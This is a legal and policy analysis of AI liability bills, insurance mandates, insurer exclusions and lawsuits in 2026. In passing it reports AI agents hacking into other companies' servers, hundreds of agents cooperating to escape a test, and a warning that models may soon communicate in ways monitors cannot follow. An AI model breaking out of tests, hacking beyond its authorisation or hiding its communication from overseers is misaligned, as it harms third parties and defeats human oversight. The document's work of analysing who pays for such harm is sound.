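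A court would also have to decide how careful a developer must be when it tests agents that can hack. There are few precedents on this, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Courts usually start from industry custom, but it is of little use here because companies have only just discovered that hundreds of agents may cooperate to escape a test. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may set a precedent, but such cases take years and often settle before a court rules.

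Ohm was fairly optimistic about the courts. He praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports. He also suggested using the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. This would be slow, because the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. It must first obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

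### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley announced plans for a bill on 29 September, the day before he chaired the hearing. Two days later he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers liable when AI agents hack. 葉 gives these terms:

| | Operators, who run the agent | Developers, who build it |
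|---|---|---|
| What they would answer for | Hacking damage or loss that the agent causes | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | Knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | Knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking |
| Kind of liability | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |

The standard for holding operators liable is high. The retailer in the laboratory example would not be liable, because it only wanted a smaller storage bill and had no idea that its agent would break into anything. It might be liable if it had watched the agent enter another company's servers a week earlier and then set it to work again without changing anything.

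The standard for developers would be much easier to breach. Since July, no frontier developer could plausibly deny having reason to know that its agents might be able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. A developer that skipped the cheap password check in the laboratory example would probably be liable under either rule.

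Roll Call had described Hawley's plan differently, as liability for "reckless design" by developers and "reckless deployment" by users. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that had never thought about passwords would escape liability under that standard, but not under one based on what it should have known.

Criminal law rarely punishes people for what they should have known, but the federal Clean Water Act, for example, makes some negligent pollution a crime. Murphy meant the threat seriously. His press release, which Targeted News Service republished, was about making developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". Prison would also deter executives at the firms that worried Shavell, those that cannot pay for the harm they cause, because executives cannot escape prison through bankruptcy or insurance.

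The threat of prison for executives may make companies less open. Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI's own disclosure and an investigation by METR. A company facing that threat would have its lawyers examine every sentence of such a disclosure, and might not invite outside investigators at all. The words "should have known" would at least prevent a developer from protecting itself simply by declining to test whether its agents can hack.

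For victims, the bill's value would depend on how it changed the CFAA's civil claims. The act defines a victim's loss to include the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost while a service is down. If an agent locked the laboratory out for a week without damaging anything, the laboratory would probably recover nothing under negligence law, but it could recover its lost revenue under the CFAA. Before such a claim could succeed against a careless developer, Congress would also have to lift or narrow the act's ban on suits over negligently designed software.

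The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general act against operators and developers. The state officials may matter more, because a president who opposes new rules for AI could discourage the Justice Department, but not the attorney general of California, from using the law.

Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. That objection applies to naming AI agents in the statute, but Congress could instead write a rule for anyone who releases an automated tool that can hack.

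Accounts differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) reported a day later that they had announced plans to do so. The second account is probably right, because Murphy's own release used the word "announced".

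### Ohm's proposal for strict liability

LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested Congress go further and amend the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers whose agents commit cyberattacks. He also recommended strict liability for both when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. A victim would have to prove what caused the injury, but not what the company knew, intended or failed to do.

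There is a good reason not to require proof of fault in these cases. Ohm pointed out that hacking laws depend on intent because legislators wrote them for human offenders. A negligence standard avoids that problem, but judges would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in controlling agents that their own developers do not fully understand. Several witnesses at the hearing expected this to get harder. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, warned that models might within 12 months communicate in a language people cannot follow, and said there was no reliable way to monitor such systems. If a developer cannot see what its agents are planning, a jury is unlikely to work out which precaution would have stopped them.

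Ohm's strict liability rule is nevertheless narrow. Hawley told the hearing that if a company made its product recklessly and an agent crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Ohm's rule would apply if a patient died in the emergency room, but not if bank customers only lost access to their money. Those customers, Hugging Face and the laboratory would all need another kind of claim. Excluding the most common losses makes the rule cheaper for developers, but it also means the rule would not have covered most of the incidents of 2026.

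Making deployers strictly liable as well is harder to justify. A hospital that uses an agent to arrange appointments cannot inspect or retrain the model. If it had to pay for an attack it could not have prevented, it might stop using agents. Developers can usually do more to reduce the risk, although a deployer that gives an agent more access than the job requires should bear some of the cost.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act and the Senate talks

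A safety group complained that Trahan's June draft with Obernolte did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft did not change developers' liability to injured people. On 7 October, after the break-ins became public, Trahan released a second draft bill devoted entirely to that liability, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act.

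*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Existing law serves third parties worst, because a customer can at least negotiate a contract with a developer or choose another one, but a stranger like the laboratory cannot. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework on the same day, aimed at "catastrophic" risks from AI.

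Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty that would apply before any harm occurred. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, developers would have to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask them for proof, but could also decline to ask to avoid burdening the industry. The proposed duty resembles the duty of care at the centre of SB 1047, with a federal official in place of California's Attorney General.

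The talks paired this duty of care with the preemption of state laws, a combination that could help or harm victims. If Congress left negligence law alone, a victim could cite a developer's failure to satisfy the secretary as evidence of carelessness. But if the federal duty replaced duties under state law, a developer that had satisfied the secretary might gain a new defence against the people its agents injured.

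The table applies the rules with known terms to the laboratory's $40 million loss.

| Rule | What someone must show | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA as it stands | A person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised | No claim against the developer or the retailer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | The retailer knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | Probably no claim against the retailer |
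| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | The developer lacked reasonable safeguards and at least should have known that the agent could hack | A good claim, if the amended act lets victims sue over poor safeguards |
| Ohm's strict liability | The incident caused serious physical injury or death | No claim, because nobody was hurt |
| Senate duty of care | The developer must show reasonable steps if the commerce secretary asks | No direct claim, but possibly useful evidence |

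### The administration's reliance on existing law

Officials close to President Trump agreed that developers should pay for harm but did not want new legislation. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes the policy as a preference for lawsuits over new rules.

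A reasonable argument for this, much like Anthropic's against the early versions of SB 1047, is that a developer expecting to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions and change them as its models change.

But the argument depends on existing law making developers pay. Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against companies whose agents cause harm. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share that responsibility. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) accepts that lawsuits could control rogue agents but thinks the law needs three changes first.

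Trump's promise about the Justice Department is the weakest part of the policy. Prosecutors need a statute, and the obvious one requires knowledge that perhaps no human had. The government could sue over damage to its own computers, but private companies would have to bring their own negligence claims for attacks on them. Bessent's and Sacks's position is more defensible, though it works better as an argument against licences and compulsory audits than against the CLAIM Act. Their approach requires usable liability law, and a bill that settles who pays when an agent causes harm would make that law more usable.

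The administration also asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September AI executives met Trump at the White House, and several signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which LaCasse calls a voluntary testing regime. It made every company responsible for developing its technology safely and described "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

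The accord is a moral commitment, so nobody can sue to enforce it, but a victim's lawyer might use it in court to show which precautions the developer had accepted as reasonable. A company that broke a public safety promise could also face a claim that it had deceived consumers.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force took a harsher tone. It said companies must disclose incidents immediately and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not specify the consequences. Nine days earlier, Ohm had testified that the law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile power exploits them. California, New York and Illinois do require companies to report some serious incidents, but to state officials.

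### The objection about China

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee sided with Trump. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to remain competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about the technology but did not want the country to "fall behind China". Ashley Moody of Florida seemed more open to legislation and asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting.

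This is a serious objection to rules that would delay new models, but a weaker one to liability. Paying for Hugging Face's repairs would hardly slow a company as large as OpenAI. Strict liability for deaths could slow it more, since developers might hold a model back until they were confident they could contain it. A rule that applied to harm in the United States would also cover Chinese developers in principle, but an American court would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country. The rule would be especially hard to enforce against free Chinese models that anyone can download, which could put American developers at some disadvantage.

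Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, told the hearing that slowing American companies could also slow China's most advanced work. He may be right if Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones. Neither he nor the senators gave a figure for how much any liability rule would slow developers.

### The November elections and the next Congress

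Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, electricity costs from data centres, and when AI companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trahan's deputy chief of staff said Trahan would pursue outside testing and legislation clarifying that companies can be responsible when AI systems act harmfully. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors feared such laws. Democrats were still working on their plans when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) on 4 December.

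Every bill that has not passed dies when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill would both have to be reintroduced. But Democrats will now choose which bills the committees consider, and the AI LEAD Act never advanced partly because Durbin did not control the Judiciary Committee's agenda.

Democratic control of committees could help victims even if no bill passes. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of their AI tools acting in ways the designers did not intend. The companies could decline, but from January committees under Democratic control can compel testimony. Lawyers bringing negligence claims will have access to anything executives say in public about what they knew.

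Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, could veto a liability bill that passed. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Hawley would presumably vote for a bill like his own, but the September hearing suggests that few of his colleagues would.

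Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, nevertheless thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. He told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Most voters already want new AI regulations, according to a Reuters poll published in October. Democrats could also attach a liability rule to a bill that Congress must pass every year, and Trump could then block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

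## Insurance: proposed mandates and insurers' withdrawal from AI risk, 2020 to 2026

Lawmakers usually deal with defendants who cannot pay by making insurance compulsory, but they have rarely tried this for AI. The most detailed attempt is the European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and included the text Parliament wanted. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

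### Parliament's plan for compulsory cover

The regulation would have made "operators" of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused and required them to carry enough liability insurance to cover the compensation they might owe. This applied to both frontend operators, such as a company running driverless buses, and backend operators, which continuously supplied the data and essential support behind the system. A frontier developer that ran its model behind another company's product might have counted as a backend operator, unless the Product Liability Directive already covered its liability.

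An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a provable financial loss. These limits would have applied to each operation of the system, however many people it harmed. If a driverless bus had killed ten people, their families would have shared at most €2 million, or €200,000 per victim if their claims were equal.

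Companies could have claimed for damaged property, which they cannot do under the revised Product Liability Directive. The medical laboratory in the earlier example, whose servers an AI agent destroyed, could have claimed if the Commission had put such agents on its high-risk list. But it would have recovered at most €1 million of its $40 million loss.

Low limits make a risk easier to insure. Parliament modelled its proposal on compulsory motor insurance, but recognised that insurers had little data on AI and worried that premiums might become prohibitive. It opposed a publicly funded EU compensation fund, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional disasters. It would also have accepted existing "voluntary corporate insurance funds" if they were large enough, so a big company could apparently have met the insurance requirement with its own money.

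The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, and its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive required no insurance. The Art of Service's *EU AI Liability Directive* says that Article 5 left that question to a later review. If the EU had adopted the directive at the end of 2024, the review would have come no earlier than the end of 2031, after two years for member states to pass national laws and five more of applying them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

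Insurers had opposed a mandate. Compulsory insurance guarantees them customers, but it can also dictate what they must cover, and Insurance Europe's *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD* predicted higher premiums and shortages of cover. It also pointed out that governments can check which vehicles are uninsured because they keep registers of them, but nobody keeps a register of AI operators. This is a good objection to a mandate for everyone who uses high-risk AI, but a weak one to a mandate for frontier developers, who are few and known to regulators.

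### No American mandate

No US state or federal bill from 2023 to 2026 requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance seems to have advanced. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists several new laws on AI developers, but none appears to be an insurance mandate. Lawmakers affected insurers mainly by proposing new grounds for lawsuits. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters to track these proposals.

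Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require liability insurance for AI companies, as they do for nuclear power. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, questions the comparison in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The American nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a defect in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. CSIS still wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, in which the government would pay for the part of a catastrophe that private insurers cannot absorb.

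The closest thing to official interest in the idea came from California. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 wrote in a draft report that "incentivizing insurance may mold market forces to better prioritize public safety". They gave this as an example of making companies bear the costs they impose on others.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied on 8 April 2025 that insurance could not do this without liability. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They reasoned that an insurer charges for what it expects to pay, and it pays only when its customer is liable. Developers who do not expect to be liable for a kind of harm have no reason to insure against it. Forcing them to buy a policy would not help, because the premium would reflect the chance of a successful lawsuit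 rather than the chance of an accident.

Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers from most claims over catastrophes. If Illinois had passed it and also required catastrophe insurance, insurers would have expected to pay almost nothing for any developer that qualified for the shield, so a careless one would have paid premiums almost as low as a careful one's.

Weil and Arnold asked the group to recommend "clear liability rules, especially for harms to non-users" alongside incentives to insure. Their argument also applies to Congress, since overriding state liability law would weaken any insurance requirement that relied on it. But clear liability is not sufficient, and Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make insurance so expensive that the rule would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

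### How insurers began excluding AI

Businesses had some cover for AI losses by default, because most commercial policies predate generative AI and do not mention it. An insurer that covers property damage could therefore have to pay even if a chatbot caused the damage. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Trout reported in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. Courts also tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

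Insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks explicitly. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Its exclusion for commercial general liability, the basic policy covering businesses that injure people or damage property, became available on 1 January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and cites a 23 April report that regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

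Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A shop could lose cover for an injury claim even if the customer wrongly blamed its AI software, because the allegation alone would trigger the exclusion.

AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. CSIS expects exclusions to become normal as policies come up for renewal, and fears that many businesses would treat uninsurable uses of AI as if the law had banned them. Some insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, as CFC did to seven kinds of policy in June 2026.

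CSIS also cites a study by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, the study marked 13 as covered, nine as partly covered and 90 as excluded. The count overstates insurers' retreat because it includes combinations that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent claim under a policy for employment disputes. The study found that cover for bodily injury and physical damage, the main losses insured by general liability policies, was still available in October 2025, but the new ISO exclusion lets insurers remove it when generative AI is involved.

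On 10 July 2026, eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. In a report that month, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. Even without an exclusion, some cyber policies might not cover an agent that acts on its own, because they depend on what a "user" did and that word may mean only employees and contractors.

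### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers can usually predict their total claims because accidents happen to different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance each year that a defect in it costs every customer $1 million. The insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year, but it owes $1 billion in a year when the defect causes harm.

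Parliament's 2020 limits would not have solved this problem, because they applied to each operation separately. A defect that caused accidents in 1,000 places could still have cost up to €3 billion.

Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, said insurers were cautious mainly because they could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. But insurers have survived smaller events of this kind. Trout notes that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums for cyber insurance.

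The lack of claims history makes it hard to set a premium. An insurer can look up what warehouse fires usually cost, but there are few cases in any one category of AI loss, and new models may fail in different ways from old ones. The AI losses that CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's bad advice to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. That range overstates the difficulty, because an insurer would price such different risks separately.

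Insurers also know less than their customers about how those customers use AI. Companies with the most dangerous systems have the most reason to buy cover, and once insured they may take less care. Underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market said in a 2025 survey that their answers mostly reflected opinion rather than data. Insurers know even less about restricted models. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and those limits also kept insurers from judging what it could do.

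### What cover frontier developers have

The Financial Times reported on 8 October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement, five times that amount, from its own funds, and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Kalinich said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers.

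Specialist insurers offer much less. The table compares their limits with some of the sums that developers might have to pay.

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that the specialist insurer Armilla will cover for one customer | $25 million |
| The laboratory's invented loss | $40 million |
| Most that AIUC will cover for one customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover in October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
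| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |

A developer with $300 million of cover could insure against the laboratory's accident, unless the policy excluded it. The shortage matters for a catastrophe or for thousands of claims at once. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear most from advanced AI.

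More cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent for ordinary policies covering professional errors. Trout expects hardly anyone to offer more than $500 million. Insurers reserve multibillion-dollar policies for risks they understand much better, such as those of airlines.

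Large companies can insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and online-platform risks since the 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive sets money aside for claims and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The developer still bears any loss that isn't reinsured.

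Developers also limit what they owe through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though the company separately protects customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims. If the retailer in the laboratory example had paid $200,000 in fees over that period under such terms and had to compensate the laboratory, it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If its own insurer had excluded AI, the retailer would pay the rest itself. The cap would not bind the laboratory, which did not agree to the terms and could still sue the developer directly.

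### Would insurers make AI safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will act as private regulators by charging careful developers less and refusing to cover reckless ones. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers probably won't do this, because they failed to do it in cybersecurity.

A 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them, as home insurers do for smoke detectors.

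The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never learned to assess customers' risk well. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most therefore based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. A sharp rise in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

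Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still because AI systems change quickly, few insurers have the expertise to examine them, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that insurers may reduce lawsuits instead of accidents. After a cyberattack, for example, the insurer's lawyers sometimes discourage written findings that plaintiffs could use in court, which also deprives the insurer of evidence about what went wrong.

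They conclude that governments should require testing, audits and incident reports instead of relying on liability, and they praise California's SB 53 for focusing on transparency. They admit that regulators, too, will struggle to choose the right safeguards. But regulators can at least make companies report incidents, which would also help insurers. Congress did not pass a law requiring broad reporting of cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California passed its data breach law.

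The best reply comes from Trout, who works for AIUC and so has an interest in the answer. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell which developers are careful, but thinks crude premiums can still reduce harm. Suppose two developers have the same revenue and only one spends heavily on safety. If premiums depend only on revenue, both pay the same, so the careful developer gets no reward. But each would pay more as its revenue grew, which gives both some reason to expand more slowly. This matters if competition is pushing companies to release models too quickly and too widely.

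Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard to require a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication). Schwarcz and Wolff respond that a company may forget to turn it on for old accounts. That is a weakness, but incomplete protection is usually better than none. Their stronger point is that few AI safeguards an insurer could demand are as well proven as this one.

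Trout therefore proposes a different kind of insurer. A mandate would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, each with at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would bar them from using their own captive insurers. Since nobody sells such policies, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would threaten to make existing insurers pool the risk. A similar pool for American nuclear plants employs engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings.

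A specialist insurer with that much money at stake would have more reason to examine models closely than the cyber insurers Schwarcz and Wolff describe. But nuclear engineers know much more about preventing a meltdown than anyone knows about preventing a new kind of AI failure. A mutual might also be lenient with the policyholders that own it.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is also weaker for rich frontier developers than for most companies, because it assumes that insurers will pay most liability costs. If a court ordered Alphabet to pay $5 billion and insurers covered $300 million, Alphabet would pay the other $4.7 billion and would have good reason to avoid another accident. A start-up that could not pay would leave its victims with the loss. Trout's mandate would give those victims up to $2 billion, but only if an insurer sold the start-up a policy.

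## Did any of these measures add real cost to frontier development?

No frontier developer seems to have paid a penalty or damages under any of the AI liability measures proposed since 2020. Most of those measures failed. California, New York and Illinois passed laws with low maximum penalties, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which does not cap damages, applies only from 9 December 2026. Developers face large claims in court, but mainly under negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws that were not written for AI.

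### The measures compared

A measure adds real cost if it is in force, applies to the company that trains the model, and could cost that company a large sum relative to its spending. The table shows where each measure stood on 6 December 2026, or the latest known position for bills that had stalled.

| Measure | Status | Who could claim | Reaches frontier developers? | Most a developer could owe |
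|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's 2020 plan for strict liability and insurance | Never became a Commission proposal | Injured people; companies for property | Possibly | €2m for death or injury, €1m for other harm, per operation |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Anyone with a fault-based claim | Mostly not | No cap |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Law; applies from 9 December | Injured individuals | Yes | No cap |
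| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Attorney General | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages |
| California SB 53 | Law | Attorney General | Yes | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Attorney General | Yes | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The state | Yes | $1m, then $3m |
| California AB 316 | Law | No new claimant | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| Rhode Island strict-liability bills | One dead, one in committee in April | Injured people | Yes | No cap |
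| Illinois SB 3590 | In subcommittee in February | Injured people | Yes | No known cap |
| California SB 813 and Illinois SB 3444 | Not passed | Would have limited claims | Yes | Less than now |
| Florida's criminal liability plan | No draft bill in September | Prosecutors | Yes | Fines and suspension of business |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Dead | No new claimant | Yes | Nothing by itself |
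| RISE Act | In committee | Would have limited claims | Yes | Less than now |
| AI LEAD Act | In committee | Individuals, attorneys general | Yes | No cap |
| House moratorium on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate | Would have blocked some state claims | Yes | Less than now |
| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft | Injured people, federal government | Yes | Damages, plus $1m or more a day for refusing evaluations |
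| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Discussion draft | Federal government | Yes | $1m a day |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced | Prosecutors, attorneys general, perhaps victims | Yes | No published figure; prison for individuals |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Third parties | Yes | No published figure |

Five of these measures became law, and all apply to frontier developers. AB 316 only removes a defence, so how much it helps a victim depends on the rest of the claim. A single penalty under any of the three disclosure laws would be negligible for a large developer. Complying with those laws may cost more than a penalty, particularly once Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028. But the leading developers already had written safety policies, and none seems to have published a figure for the cost of the extra work.

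The Product Liability Directive is therefore the only enacted measure that could cost a frontier developer a great deal. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 20 million EU users, one medically recognised injury a year for every 10,000 users would cost its maker €60 million a year. The directive covers only products released from 9 December, so nobody can have claimed under it yet, and the first awards are probably years away.

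### Is a chatbot a product?

Congress had not resolved this question when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs a platform of chatbot characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court concluded that a chatbot app is a product when the claim concerns defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression within it.

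Lawyers can use the distinction to decide how to write a complaint. A parent who objects to one cruel sentence is complaining about expression, while a parent who objects that the app kept a distressed user talking for hours, or never checked a child's age, is complaining about design. Most chatbot injuries involve both, so a plaintiff can often choose the better argument.

The ruling helps victims less than the AI LEAD Act would have. It came from a trial court early in the case, other courts need not follow it, and no jury went on to decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Calling a chatbot a product also doesn't make its developer strictly liable for a bad design. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law,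 at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

OpenAI is relying on a different defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own servers received his questions about when the campus was busiest, which weakens this argument, but the court would still have to accept that OpenAI should have been looking for such questions among those of all its other users.

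### A settlement without a price

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms are secret and that the companies did not admit liability in the court filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit after the agreement, leaving 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement meant no appeal court would review the ruling on products.

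Google was a defendant because of a $2.7 billion licensing deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to the company. According to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*, the families argued that Google had substantially helped develop the harmful technology. This is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer settling a claim over injuries from a chatbot, although another company owned the chatbot.

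Nobody outside the deal can tell whether it was expensive, because the terms are secret. For scale, a payment of $27 million would have been 1 percent of what Google had paid for the licence. The secrecy also means that insurers get no new claims data from the deal.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more claims than Character.AI did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days in October 2026. Eight came from states, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and the other four came from people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that filed those four, had already filed a dozen others with its co-counsel.

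California's courts have gathered many of the private cases into a single coordinated proceeding, which could matter as much to victims as some of the failed bills. Their lawyers can share experts and documents, which makes each case cheaper to prove. If the evidence is bad for OpenAI, the company will also face pressure to settle all the cases at once.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state is seeking damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer protection law. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In an announcement, the Florida Attorney General accused both of putting speed to market ahead of safety and disregarding experts' warnings.

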